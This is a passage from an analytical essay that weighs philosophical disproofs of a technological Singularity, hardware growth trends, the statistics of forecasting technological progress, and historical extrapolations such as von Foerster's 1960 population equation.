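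In their 2012 chapter, Bringsjord and colleagues asked readers to suppose that people are infinite-time Turing machines, while AI and the process of creating it are limited to ordinary Turing machines. On those assumptions, AI can never reach human level. In the same collection, the futurist Michael Anissimov replied that he saw no basis for thinking that people are infinite-time machines. He argued that decades of cognitive science support treating the brain as an ordinary computer that does a great many things in parallel. He compared the suggestion to the older belief that an immaterial soul moves the body, and saw both as attempts to find something in people that no machine could have.

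Anissimov shows why the supposition isn't a disproof. But Bringsjord and colleagues introduced it only to show that human-level AI isn't certain, which it does because nobody can rule it out. Anissimov's other main argument that a computer can be intelligent rests on the Church–Turing thesis, that a Turing machine can carry out any step-by-step procedure. The argument works only if intelligence consists of such procedures. Most cognitive scientists accept that it does, as he said, but they have not proved it.

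Bringsjord later made a stronger claim, calling the Singularity a mathematical impossibility in *What AI Machines Won't Be Able to Achieve*, a 2022 Mind Matters News podcast interview. Good's argument requires each machine to create a smarter one. Bringsjord said that a machine at one level of computing power cannot create a machine at a higher level, because otherwise theorems about the limits of each level would be meaningless.

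Chalmers had answered an earlier version of this argument in 2012. If people are equivalent to Turing machines, mice, apes, ordinary people and Einstein all belong to the same class, although their intelligence differs enormously. Nothing suggests that Einstein was near the top of that class, so it may also include machines far more intelligent than him that still can't solve the halting problem. Chalmers also doubted the theorem's relevance to real machines. It covers only what a computer can produce from its own resources and digital inputs. If nature contains physical processes that no Turing machine can imitate, a computer that controls laboratory equipment could in principle build something that uses them.

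The class of a machine determines what it could compute if it had unlimited time. Two machines of the same class can still differ greatly in what they finish by a deadline. Suppose a van has to leave a depot, visit 24 towns and return by the shortest route. One program tries every order of the towns. There are about 6.2 × 10²³ orders, so a computer that checks a billion a second needs about 20 million years, and one a thousand times as fast would still need almost 20,000 years. A second program finds the best routes through small groups of towns and builds longer routes from them. It needs roughly 20 billion steps, which take about 20 seconds at a billion steps a second. Both programs give the same answer and run on machines of the same class.

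Bringsjord anticipates part of this reply by repeating his 2012 point that speed is not intelligence. He notes that nobody asks how quickly Aristotle worked out his logic, and that Proust could take a long time over a single sentence. Chalmers also treats intelligence and speed as separate. But the second program is better because of its method, and Bringsjord says that finding the right process is harder than making hardware run fast. A machine could find better methods of designing machines without leaving its class, and that would be enough to start Good's argument.

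Bringsjord also offered tests he thought machines would fail. He said a machine could "absolutely not" turn a single sentence into a coherent 500-word story without plagiarising, and that no AI had ever contributed to mathematics alongside people. AI systems now do both, and they run on ordinary computers, so neither ability requires a higher class of machine.

### The argument from Gödel's theorem

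The philosopher J. R. Lucas in 1961, and later the physicist Roger Penrose, argued that a theorem of the logician Kurt Gödel shows that the human mind surpasses any computer. The theorem applies to any set of axioms and rules, F, that includes basic arithmetic, never contradicts itself, and is precise enough for a computer to check its proofs. Gödel showed how to construct, for any such F, a statement about numbers, G, that amounts to "F does not prove G". If F proved G, it could also prove that F proves G, which contradicts G. Since F never contradicts itself, it does not prove G, and G is therefore true.

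Lucas argues that a person can follow this reasoning and see that G is true, but a computer that proves only what F proves cannot. He concludes that the person is not equivalent to that computer, and that the same argument applies to any other computer, with its own F and G.

The usual reply is that the person has shown only that G is true *if F never contradicts itself*, which F can also prove. To conclude that G is true, the person must also know that F never contradicts itself. Mathematicians can be confident of this for simple axioms, but nobody would know it about a program as complicated as a mind. People also contradict themselves, and Gödel's theorem doesn't apply to systems that contradict themselves.

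Chalmers rejects Penrose's argument from Gödel's theorem, and adds that it would do little to rule out a Singularity even if it were sound. Penrose holds that the brain relies on quantum processes that no algorithm can reproduce, but he still regards it as a physical mechanism. If so, engineers could try to build artificial systems that use the same processes. These systems would not be ordinary computers, but Chalmers's premises don't require them to be. Gödel's theorem also has little to do with designing machines, since an AI system that can't prove one specially constructed statement might still be far better than any person at improving AI.

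### The argument from complex systems

The biologist and entrepreneur Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith make a different case. Landgrebe and Smith (2022), in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, argue that human-level general intelligence is impossible in a machine:

1. The only way to build it is to emulate the human brain and nervous system in software.
2. To emulate a system, engineers need a mathematical model that predicts how it behaves.
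3. No one can build such a model of a complex system.
4. The human brain and nervous system form a complex system.

They call a system complex if its behaviour depends on a long history and averages over its past don't reliably predict what it will do next. Having many parts isn't enough. A turbulent fluid is one of the simplest examples. They hold that engineers will never build a machine with even the general intelligence of a crow, and compare the idea to a perpetual motion machine. The second edition, published in 2025, keeps the same core argument.

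In *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2024), the computer scientist William Rapaport disputes the first three premises. He says "no one can build such a model" could mean either that nobody currently knows how or that no method could ever exist. Landgrebe and Smith need the second meaning, but he finds that their evidence supports only the first. They argue that each known type of mathematical model fails. For the claim that no new type will succeed, they appeal to the judgment of leading physicists, including Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg. Rapaport contrasts this with Turing's proof that a program that solved the halting problem would lead to a contradiction, which rules out every future method as well as the known ones.

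The comparison with perpetual motion fails for a similar reason. An engineer can reject a new design for a perpetual motion machine without examining it, because it would break well-tested laws of physics. Physicists have no comparable law that forbids a useful model of a brain.

Rapaport also questions whether AI needs such a model. He distinguishes emulation, which copies how a system works in detail, from simulation, which only has to produce the same results. Most AI researchers aim for simulation. Landgrebe and Smith want self-driving cars to be as reliable as a mathematical proof, for example, but people don't drive that reliably, and a car that had fewer serious accidents than people do would be good enough. Every model leaves things out, including the ones in people's heads. Landgrebe and Smith have since denied that they demand perfection. They say mathematicians can't model complex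 systems to any useful degree, so researchers have no idea how to produce even an imperfect emulation of intelligence.

That answer still assumes that engineers must model intelligence before they can produce it. Evolution produced brains without a model. Developers of current AI systems don't write equations for human thought either. They train a network on a large amount of data, automatically adjusting it when its outputs are wrong, and then test what it can do. They often can't predict its behaviour in detail. Landgrebe and Smith call such systems narrow, and a system that performs well on many tasks might still fail at others, but someone has to test it to find out which.

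Simon (2024), in *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?*, reconstructs a related argument from an earlier article by the same two authors. The argument is that computers cannot adequately model some complex systems, yet people cope with them. If brains were computers, they could cope only by having an adequate model, so brains are not computers. The weak point is the assumption that coping requires an adequate model. A person can cross a busy street with only a rough idea of what the drivers will do, and a computer might manage with one too.

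### Why no date follows

None of these disproofs rules out a Singularity, and Chalmers's argument doesn't establish one, because nobody has shown that his third premise is true. Even if all three premises are true, it doesn't follow that a Singularity will happen within a century. Under his premises, human-level AI will arrive "before long", meaning within centuries, and each of the next two steps will come "soon after", meaning within decades. His conclusion is that AI far beyond people will arrive "before too long", the sum of these three periods, which he describes as within centuries, give or take an extra one. If people create human-level AI in 2160 and each of the next two steps takes 40 years, all three premises are true, but AI far beyond people doesn't arrive until 2240.

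His own timetable for brain emulation is even slower. In 2012 he thought that by 2100 people would probably be able to simulate individual brain cells and their connections very well. He allowed another century for the rest of the brain's structure, and one more for the body and its surroundings. He called these "seat-of-the-pants estimates". In 2010 he wrote that he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades. He could have changed any of these informed guesses without altering a premise.

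Some arguments seem to produce a date. In 1985 the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff described what Chalmers calls a speed explosion, and Yudkowsky gave a short version in 1996. Suppose computing speed doubles after every two years of researchers' work, and human-level AI systems take over the research. The first doubling takes two years. The AI systems then think twice as fast, so they do the next two years' work in one year, the following two years' work in six months, and so on. These times (2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + …) add up to four years. Physical limits would stop the process before then, but computing speed could already have risen enormously.

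The arithmetic is correct, but the four-year total depends entirely on the assumption about how much work each doubling takes. If each takes 20 years of work, the total is 40 years. If the first takes two years of work and each later one takes twice as much as the one before, the extra work cancels the extra speed. Speed then keeps doubling every two years, as it did before the machines took over.

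## What the record of computer hardware shows

The speed argument starts from a doubling every two years, a figure taken from the history of computer hardware. Hardware growth is also the longest measured trend in the case for a Singularity. It has come partly from better chips and partly from more spending on them, and these two sources of growth have very different prospects over a century.

### Moore's law and Kurzweil's longer curve

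In 1965 Gordon Moore, head of research at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor, published a forecast of the number of components, such as transistors, on the type of chip that cost least per component. He had only a handful of data points, which showed that the number had roughly doubled every year, from one in 1959 to about 60 in 1965. Moore extended the trend for ten years and predicted 65,000 components by 1975.

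The most complex chips of 1975 came close to Moore's forecast, but that year he predicted slower growth. Part of the earlier growth had come from layouts that left less of each chip empty, and he thought designers had little room left to improve them. He expected the number of components on a chip to double every two years from about 1980. Intel's first microprocessor, released in 1971, had 2,300 transistors. Each of the two pieces of silicon in Nvidia's 2024 Blackwell AI chip has 104 billion, which is about 25 doublings in 53 years, or one every 2.1 years.

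A transistor count doesn't measure how much computing people can afford. Kurzweil therefore plotted calculations per second per thousand dollars from the start of the twentieth century onward. His chart, which he published in several versions up to *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), covers five technologies: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. He estimated that the amount of computing a dollar bought doubled about every three years early in the century, every two years in the middle and every year by the end. He made this series central to a general law of accelerating progress.

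Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, cite two other long series of computer performance that also grew faster than exponentially, and suggest that a steady Moore's law may be a reasonable approximation only over spans of 50 years or less.

The acceleration does not seem to have continued. If the doubling time had kept shrinking after 2000, it would now be well under a year. Genewein and colleagues estimate that compute per dollar has grown 1.5-fold a year over the past six decades, which means a doubling every 1.7 years. The research group Epoch AI finds the same doubling time for the AI chips sold between 2023 and 2025. These series measure different machines in different ways, and comparing a relay calculator with a modern chip is rougher still, so small differences in the rate mean little. But a doubling time of a few months would be hard to miss.

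### What slowed after 2005

For decades, smaller transistors were also faster. The engineer Robert Dennard and his colleagues showed in 1974 that if designers shrink a transistor and lower its voltage in proportion, it switches faster, and a given area of chip gives off no more heat. By about 2005 this method had stopped working. At very low voltages, current leaks through transistors that should be off, so designers could no longer lower the voltage much, and faster chips would have overheated.

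Growth in clock speed, the number of steps a processor takes each second, slowed abruptly after 2004. The clock speed of Intel's fastest desktop processors rose almost 240-fold between 1985 and 2004, from 16 megahertz to 3.8 gigahertz, but reached only 6.2 gigahertz over the next twenty years. The cost of a transistor also stopped falling around 2012, by some industry estimates, although Intel disputed this for its own chips.

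Chip makers kept total compute rising by using the extra transistors to do more calculations at once. Graphics processors, which companies first designed to draw images, suit AI particularly well. Most of the work in a neural network consists of multiplying large tables of numbers, and the individual multiplications don't have to wait for one another. Epoch AI calculates that Nvidia's GB300 chip costs about 5.5 times as much as its P100 did in 2016, after inflation, and performs about 200 times as well, so a dollar buys roughly 37 times the performance. (This measure gives no credit for merely switching to shorter, less precise numbers, which has added a further gain for AI.)

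This matters because the speed argument needs AI researchers who think faster. Parallel chips can speed up a neural network, but only to a limit. If a tenth of a task consists of steps that must follow one another, even an unlimited number of processors can finish it at most ten times as fast as one. Beyond that limit, extra hardware lets more AI researchers work side by side but doesn't make each one think faster, so the argument's sum of two years, one year and six months no longer applies.

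### Trends as forecasts

In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) used hindcasting to test how far extrapolated trends can be trusted. They took cost records for 62 technologies, including transistors, aluminium, beer and solar panels, each covering between 10 and 39 years. For every possible starting year, they fitted a trend to the data available up to then, forecast the years that followed, and compared the forecasts with what happened.

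The team compared several rules for predicting cost. Under the general form of Moore's law, cost falls by a fixed percentage each year. Under Wright's law, which the engineer Theodore Wright proposed for aircraft in 1936, cost falls by a fixed percentage each time the total number of units ever produced doubles. Wright's law predicted cost best, and Moore's law was close behind. Computer hardware improved much faster than the other technologies, but the pattern of improvement was much the same.

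Forecast errors grew with the time horizon. Nagy and colleagues measured error as the logarithm of the ratio between the forecast and actual cost, and found that its square root started at about 0.17 and grew by about 0.025 a year. With base-10 logarithms, a typical forecast would be wrong by a factor of 1.5 after ten years and 2.8 after twenty. If this trend continued for a century, the typical error would be a factor of more than ten million. Nobody has tested the trend that far, since the longest record was 39 years.

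Farmer and Lafond explained why the errors grow. In their model, the logarithm of cost changes each year by a fixed amount plus a random shock, and the shocks add up instead of cancelling out. In its simplest version, the expected squared error of a forecast is approximately

K² × (τ + τ²/m)

where K is the typical size of a yearly shock, τ is the number of years ahead, and m is the number of past yearly changes used to estimate the trend. The first term in the bracket comes from the accumulating shocks. The second comes from having estimated the trend slightly wrong, an error that matters more the further one extends the line. With 37 yearly changes, as in the transistor record, the two terms are 10 and 2.7 for a ten-year forecast. For a hundred-year forecast they are 100 and 270, so most of the uncertainty comes from not knowing the trend itself precisely enough.

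Farmer and Lafond tested the model on 53 technologies, making 6,391 forecasts of up to 20 years ahead, each based on only five yearly changes. The errors grew with time about as predicted, but they were larger than the simplest version of the model allows, because good and bad years tend to come in runs. The table applies the best-fitting version to their figures for transistors, whose cost fell by about 39 percent a year.

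| Years ahead | Central forecast: transistors per dollar, as a multiple of the starting value | Range with about a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 150 | 15 to 1,500 |
| 100 | 5 × 10²¹ | 2 × 10¹⁶ to 2 × 10²⁷ |

The ten-year forecast is useful because it is quite definite that a dollar will buy many more transistors, though vague about how many. The hundred-year range spans eleven powers of ten, and even its bottom end is an improvement of 20 million billion times, which should make one suspicious of the model over that period. The model sets no limit on improvement, and its error range holds only while cost keeps falling by the same kind of process. If the cost of a transistor really did level off around 2012, then by 2022 it was already far outside the range of a forecast made in 2012.

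The test was also easier than real forecasting. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen over the full record, including nuclear electricity, whose cost rose. A forecaster at the start of the record could not have known which ones to drop. Even the technologies they kept tended to improve a little more slowly than forecast at horizons beyond 11 years, although there were fewer cases to judge by.

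The choice between Moore's law and Wright's law makes little difference over ten years but a great deal over a hundred. Production of most of these technologies grew exponentially, and as long as it does, the two laws give nearly the same forecasts. A follow-up study, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), found that the two laws' forecasts usually err in the same direction and by similar amounts. But suppose a factory has made the same number of chips every year for ten years and continues to do so. Its cumulative output doubles after another 10 years, then another 20, then another 40. Under Wright's law, cost reductions would slow in the same way, whereas under Moore's law they would continue at the same rate. If Wright's law is correct, the trend depends on people buying ever more chips, which they cannot do indefinitely.

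### The effort behind the trend

Companies also had to put far more labour and capital into research to keep Moore's law going. The economist Nicholas Bloom and three colleagues measured research productivity in semiconductors by dividing the growth rate of transistor density, which had stayed roughly constant at about 35 percent a year, by the amount of research that chip companies and their suppliers were doing. According to Thorstad, who uses their result against the Singularity hypothesis, this productivity fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014.

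An eighteenfold increase in research effort over 43 years means that it doubled about every ten years. If productivity kept falling at that rate, keeping Moore's law going for another century would take more than 800 times as much research as today. There are not enough people to do that much research, so machines would have to do most of it. Thorstad considers the situation unsustainable. He reports that many forecasters expect Moore's law to end during the 2020s, and that most of the others think it already has.

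Whether research productivity fell depends on how one measures it. Bloom and his colleagues treat each 35 percent improvement as the same achievement, although it meant adding billions of transistors to a chip in 2014 and only hundreds in 1971. A researcher in 2014 achieved far more than one in 1971 if the measure is transistors added. Percentages are still the right measure for judging the prospect of a Singularity, because the case for one depends on percentage growth continuing or rising.

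The finding shows that the trend depends on a growing amount of research and is not a law of nature. It does not show that the trend must stop soon. Companies paid for the extra research because better chips earned them more, and AI has since made chips far more profitable.

### Better chips and more spending

In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. In 2023 it had grown roughly sixfold, as companies rushed to buy Nvidia's new H100 chip after the release of ChatGPT. Some signs suggest that growth has slowed further since 2024, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a pause before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

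The year 2023 was exceptional. Since 2019, the total computing power of Nvidia's chips has grown about 2.3-fold a year, according to Epoch AI.

Epoch AI's figures show how much of the growth came from higher spending and how much from better performance per dollar. The next table adds up the figures for the 24 kinds of chip in its price data, with spending in 2025 dollars.

| Quarter | Spending on AI chips | Performance per dollar (H100 in 2025 = 1) | Compute bought (first quarter of 2023 = 1) |
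|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter of 2023 | $3.8 billion | 0.92 | 1 |
| First quarter of 2024 | $22.4 billion | 0.94 | 6 |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | $60.1 billion | 2.3 | 40 |

Almost all of the sixfold rise in the first year came from spending. The chips that companies bought in early 2024 offered hardly more performance per dollar than those bought a year earlier. After that, spending rose 2.7-fold, and performance per dollar rose 2.5-fold as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Epoch AI estimates that performance per dollar grew about 49 percent a year over the whole period, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 36 to 66 percent.

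These figures use the peak performance on each chip's data sheet, but the real gain depends on the task. The gain has been larger for AI agents, which work through long tasks in many steps. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while the raw computing capacity of AI chips grew 2.6-fold.

If the total compute bought grows 2.5-fold a year and each dollar buys 49 percent more compute each year, spending has to grow by about 68 percent a year. Spending will stop growing at that rate before compute per dollar stops improving.

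### Power, money and physical limits

Epoch AI estimates that capital spending on AI is already approaching $1 trillion a year. World economic output is roughly $120 trillion a year, and AI spending that grew by 68 percent a year from $1 trillion would exceed that in a little over nine years. The strain began to show in 2026, when capital spending by five of the largest cloud companies was on track to overtake their operating cash flow by the third quarter, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. The companies can borrow, and AI may earn back what it costs, but one industry still could not buy more than the world produces.

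Electricity is another constraint. AI computing draws tens of gigawatts, comparable to the state of New York. Epoch AI surveyed more than 500 AI supercomputers and found that, in the leading ones, performance grew 2.5-fold a year between 2019 and 2025 while power requirements doubled every year, so most of the gain came with a matching rise in power. If all AI computing used 30 gigawatts and its demand doubled every year, in about seven years it would need as much electricity as the whole world generates now. The supply of fast memory and of the advanced packaging that joins memory and processor also limited production of AI chips in 2025, although chip makers had enough processors, according to Epoch AI.

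Physics sets looser limits. Silicon atoms are only a few tenths of a nanometre apart, so engineers can halve the dimensions of a transistor perhaps five more times before its smallest parts are the size of atoms. They can also stack transistors in layers, but this adds heat. The physicist Rolf Landauer showed in 1961 that erasing one bit of information releases at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules of heat at room temperature.

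Today's chips use far more energy than this minimum. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* puts the combined computing power of all AI chips at more than 15 million H100s and their power draw at over 10 gigawatts. Each H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second. If every operation erased just one bit, Landauer's minimum for the total would be about 40 watts. Real operations erase many more bits, but chips could still become much more efficient.

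Compute cannot keep growing at the present rate for a century. Growth of 2.5-fold a year for 100 years would multiply it by 2.5¹⁰⁰, or about 6 × 10³⁹. After 39 years, the minimum heat from computing would equal all the sunlight that reaches the Earth. After 100 years, it would equal the output of about 700 trillion Suns, thousands of times that of our galaxy. If spending stayed constant and only chips improved, at 49 percent a year, compute would multiply by about 2 × 10¹⁷ in a century and reach the sunlight limit after about 90 years.

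Engineers might get around Landauer's limit with reversible computing, which avoids erasing information, though nobody has built a practical reversible computer. More fundamental limits are further off. The physicist Seth Lloyd calculated in 2000 that quantum mechanics allows a kilogram of matter to perform about 5 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second, but a computer that fast would be as hot as a nuclear explosion. Physics therefore doesn't forbid computers vastly more powerful than today's, but it makes the extrapolated figure of 10⁴⁰ worthless as a forecast for machines on Earth.

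### How much growth the claim needs

A Singularity could happen within a century even if hardware stops improving sooner. An H100 already performs about as many operations per second as the human brain does by some estimates, so human-level AI may not need much faster chips.

In a modest forecast, performance per dollar grows by 49 percent a year for 15 years, yearly spending rises another tenfold, and each then levels off. Companies would then be buying about 4,000 times as much compute each year as they do now. Fifteen years is within the range that hindcasting has tested, and a tenfold rise in spending would take less than a tenth of today's world output. Either figure could be too high, but neither conflicts with a known physical limit.

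Better methods would add to this. Genewein and colleagues estimate that even if investment in hardware stopped growing, better chips and more efficient methods would together cut the cost of computing a fixed AI workload at least fourfold a year. At that rate, the workload would be at least a million times cheaper after ten years. Most of this gain comes from methods, for which the record is shorter than for chips. Whether 4,000 or a million times the compute would make machines more capable than people depends on how much extra compute improves their abilities.

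The hardware record lends less support to the claim that self-improvement will accelerate. For decades, engineers have used each generation of computers to design the next, and modern chips are far too complicated to design by hand. If this feedback were strong enough to drive an explosion, the percentage growth rate would probably have risen. Instead, it stayed near 50 percent a year for six decades, while chip companies needed more and more people to maintain it. However, that trend comes from a time when people did the research, and AI systems that could replace them would make this feedback much stronger.

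## Extrapolating from accelerating curves

Supporters of the Singularity often treat computer hardware as one example of a wider acceleration in technology. Eden and colleagues call this reasoning the Argument from Acceleration and set it out roughly as follows:

1. Technological progress has been accelerating for a long time.
2. There are good reasons to think that it will go on accelerating for at least several more decades.
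3. If it does, technology will radically transform people's bodies, minds, societies and economies.

If all three premises hold, a radical transformation is likely. Kurzweil expects it around 2045. The argument doesn't depend on machines that design better machines, so it could succeed even if Good's mechanism fails. But it also includes no explanation of what causes the acceleration, and without one it is hard to say how long the acceleration will last.

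### Has technology been accelerating?

The argument predates computers. In 1904 the American historian Henry Adams proposed a "law of acceleration" and suggested measuring progress by how much coal society consumed. According to Eden and colleagues, he later used his formulas to argue that the process would climax by about 2025. Adams had seen world coal output double roughly every ten years during the nineteenth century. At that rate it would have grown about 4,000-fold between 1900 and 2020, but it grew about tenfold, and total energy use grew less than twentyfold.

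In 1970 the futurists Alvin and Heidi Toffler observed that the output of advanced societies doubled every 15 years, and that this doubling time was shrinking. It has since lengthened. At 2 percent growth a year, typical of rich countries this century, output takes 35 years to double.

In *Singular Simplicity* (2008), the philosopher Alfred Nordmann doubted that technology as a whole had accelerated. He compared his own life with that of his grandmother, who was born in the 1880s and died in the 1960s. She saw the arrival of electric light, telephones, cars, aeroplanes, antibiotics and nuclear power, and child mortality in industrialised countries fell by 80 percent in those years. Nordmann, born in 1956, thought he had mainly seen the growth of information technology. One reader tried to compile a list that would support him, but found dozens of changes since 1957, including medical scanners,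 mobile phones and communication satellites. Neither list settles the question, because nobody has a common unit for measuring advances as different as vaccines and mobile phones.

Where a unit exists, the results are mixed. Computing power per dollar accelerated for much of the twentieth century, but drug research became less productive. Thorstad cites a finding that a billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research produced more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. The first premise is therefore true of some technologies in some periods, and a supporter has to explain why those are the ones that matter.

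### A chart of milestones

Kurzweil tried to capture progress as a whole by plotting major events. An early chart in *The Singularity Is Near* uses data that the physicist Theodore Modis collected from about fifteen lists of turning points in the history of the universe. Modis grouped 302 entries into 28 milestones, from the Big Bang to the Internet. The gaps between milestones shrink from billions of years to decades.

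Modis thinks the data don't support a Singularity. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, a chapter in the collection edited by Eden and colleagues, he assumed that all the milestones were equally important, and defined importance as the change a milestone brings multiplied by the time until the next one. A milestone followed by a gap of 100 years therefore brings ten times as much change as one followed by a gap of 1,000 years. He then fitted an exponential curve and an S-shaped curve to the results. On the exponential curve, each milestone brings slightly more than twice the change of the one before, so each gap is slightly less than half as long. Milestones were due in 2009, 2015, 2018, 2020 and 2021, and by 2022 there would be one every six days, with infinite change less than a year later. On the S-shaped curve, the next milestones are due in 2033, 2078 and 2146.

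Extending the pattern in the chart gives a date for infinite change that has already passed, though Kurzweil never adopted that date.

The milestones are also weak evidence, because people chose them. Modis admits that only twelve of his lists were independent, that he supplied the dates for one, and that another consisted of his own guesses. He also suggests that recent events may only seem crowded together because people remember the recent past in more detail; someone once told him that Facebook belonged on the list because it was just as important as the Internet.

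His dates fit this explanation well. Measured in years before 2000, three of the milestones lie between 1,000 and 10,000 years ago, three between 10,000 and 100,000, and three between 10 million and 100 million. Anyone who recalls the past in less detail the further back it goes will produce a list like this, with gaps that shrink towards the date of writing. A scholar in 1500 who chose events in the same way would have found them clustered towards 1500.

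### S-curves and the law of accelerating returns

Modis mainly objects to the second premise. He argues that all natural growth follows an S-curve, because its speed depends both on how much has already grown and on how much room is left. Rabbits in a fenced field multiply almost exponentially while there are few of them, then their numbers level off as they run out of grass.

Kurzweil replied in the same volume that he had made this point himself. According to his law of accelerating returns, basic measures of information technology, such as calculations per second per dollar, grow exponentially across successive methods. Each method, such as shrinking vacuum tubes or shrinking transistors, follows its own S-curve. When one approaches its limit, engineers move to another, and the overall growth continues. Kurzweil dismissed several of Modis's examples, including car accidents, AIDS cases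 and the size of the US economy, because they are not information technologies. He accepted that physics sets a final limit, but calculated that computing could still improve trillions-fold before reaching it.

Modis answers that a chain of small S-curves can itself form part of a larger one. Chemists, for example, discovered the stable elements in four waves over three centuries, and then there were no more to find. So the two men agree that growth in computing will end but disagree about when. Kurzweil's law doesn't settle this, since engineers may have found new methods before, but that doesn't guarantee that another one exists. The law also depends on which measures count as basic, since clock speed is a measure of information technology too and has hardly grown since 2004.

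S-curves are no better at locating the limit. In 2012 Modis put the ceiling for Internet use in the United States at 72 percent of the population, but use has since passed 90 percent. He expected the number of transistors on a chip to rise at most eightfold. Intel's largest processor that year had 3.1 billion, which gives a ceiling of about 25 billion, but each piece of Nvidia's Blackwell chip has 104 billion. His model case was US oil production, which had mostly fallen since 1970. Fracking then restarted growth and took production to a new record in 2018, just as Kurzweil says new methods restart growth in computing.

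Also in the 2012 collection, the philosophers Alessio Plebe and Pietro Perconti gave another reason to expect a slowdown. They argued that research on one part of intelligence keeps revealing other parts that need research. In their model, each known part gets closer to a solution every year, but new parts appear every five or eight years, so the total distance from full intelligence stops shrinking or grows. The model described AI research fairly well when each ability needed its own program. It fits less well now that a single system trained on a broad range of data acquires many abilities at once.

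Nordmann objected to extrapolation even where the past trend is real. He wrote that Moore's law held partly because the chip industry adopted it as a plan and spent huge sums to keep to it. Other fields have no such plan. His example was the speed at which people could send signals from their brains to a computer. It rose from 2 bits a minute in 2002 to 40 bits, or five letters, a minute in 2006. Enthusiasts extended the trend and predicted communication as fast as speech by 2020. Nordmann pointed out that sending the bits took great concentration, and that removing this obstacle would require much more knowledge of how the brain produces thoughts.

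The prediction failed, but not by much. In 2023, teams at Stanford and the University of California, San Francisco decoded attempted speech from brain implants at 62 and 78 words a minute, up to about half the speed of conversation. The old trend line gave no reason to expect this, because the teams used neural networks and recorded the brain's signals for speech.

A trend alone can't establish the third premise. By Kurzweil's count, the amount of computing a dollar buys has already increased by a factor of trillions without causing a Singularity. Further increases would bring one only if they crossed some threshold. In his reply to Modis, Vinge said the central question was how much computing power and software superhuman intelligence requires, and whether progress will get that far. If he is right, the trend doesn't have to last forever, but someone has to estimate the threshold.

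### The population equation of 1960

The best-known extrapolation of an accelerating curve is von Foerster's population forecast, whose date for infinity passed in November 2026. He and his colleagues Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot based their equation on 24 estimates, from the time of Christ to 1958:

N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

Here N is the number of people and t is the year. The exponent is so close to 1 that the curve is almost a simple hyperbola. The curve differed from the estimates by about 7 percent on average.

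Von Foerster and his two colleagues chose this kind of curve because people can communicate and cooperate. They suggested that a larger human population would therefore cope better with nature and grow faster. In most other species, a larger population means more competition for food, so growth slows. *Population Growth, Energy Use, and the Implications* (2018), a later study of the same equation, gives a rate equivalent to 0.5 percent growth a year for every billion people. On that rule, 3 billion people would increase by 1.5 percent a year and 6 billion by 3 percent.

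The table compares the original equation with rounded United Nations estimates.

| Year | Population, equation (billions) | Population, actual (billions) | Yearly growth, equation | Yearly growth, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 | 1.9% | 1.8% |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 | 2.7% | 1.7% |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 | 3.7% | 1.3% |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.9 | 14% | 0.9% |

For more than thirty years, the equation seemed to underestimate population. Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, notes that population was still above its prediction in 1994. But the growth rate had peaked in the 1960s and by 1990 was well below the rate the equation predicted. This may be why writers date the failure differently. *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (2025) says the divergence became evident from the late 1970s, while Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of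 Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, finds that population followed a similar curve until 2000. In 1990, the total population alone would have suggested that the forecast was on track, even though growth no longer followed the equation.

That process was the balance of births and deaths. As societies became richer and learned more about medicine, death rates fell, while birth rates at first stayed high, so growth sped up as population rose. Then the world average fell from about five children per woman in the 1960s to about 2.3 in 2020, and a larger population no longer meant faster growth.

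Anyone who knew about birth rates could have calculated in 1960 that the equation would have to fail by about 2009. Even the countries with the highest birth rates have had only about 55 births a year per 1,000 people, so world population could not grow by more than about 5.5 percent a year even if nobody died. From 2009 on, the equation predicts faster growth than that.

The long record was also a weaker test of the equation than it seemed. Von Foerster and his colleagues calculated that Charlemagne could have predicted the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. These shrinking errors made the forecast look increasingly reliable, but population had doubled only four or five times in nearly 2,000 years, and the equation required more than three doublings between 1960 and 2020. Measured in doublings, a forecast made in 1960 for 2020 extended more than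 half as far as the whole record.

The curve's fit to past data was also partly a coincidence. Yakovenko finds that no single hyperbola describes all of history. Growth sped up about fourfold around 1700, which he attributes to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels, and his hyperbola applies only after that. He then extends a new curve, in which population peaks at 8.23 billion in 2030. Thorstad cites a United Nations projection that accounts for births and deaths, in which population levels off at around 11 billion by 2100.

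Some of this applies to AI. A total can stay on an accelerating curve for years after its growth rate has departed from it, so the growth rate is the better measure to track. The record should also cover many doublings. The number of transistors on a chip has doubled about 25 times, which is a better record than population offers, but another century at the same pace would require almost twice that many further doublings.

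Population growth slowed for a reason that doesn't apply to AI. Parents had fewer children as they grew richer, but AI companies have so far spent more on chips as their revenue has grown. A company can also copy a trained AI system in minutes if it has the chips to run it, whereas a child takes about two decades to grow up. AI may run into limits of money, electricity or ideas, but we can't predict when from the history of population growth.

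### Growth over thousands of years

The economy has also accelerated over the very long run, as Christiano pointed out in his reply to Felten at Princeton CITP. He noted that population once grew by 0.001 percent a year, then by 0.01, 0.1 and eventually 1 percent.

In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer proposed that, because everyone can use an idea once somebody has had it, a population twice as large should improve its technology about twice as fast. Better technology produces more food, which supports more people, who have more ideas. If people use all the extra food to raise more children, the population's growth rate rises in proportion to its size, which produces a hyperbola like von Foerster's.

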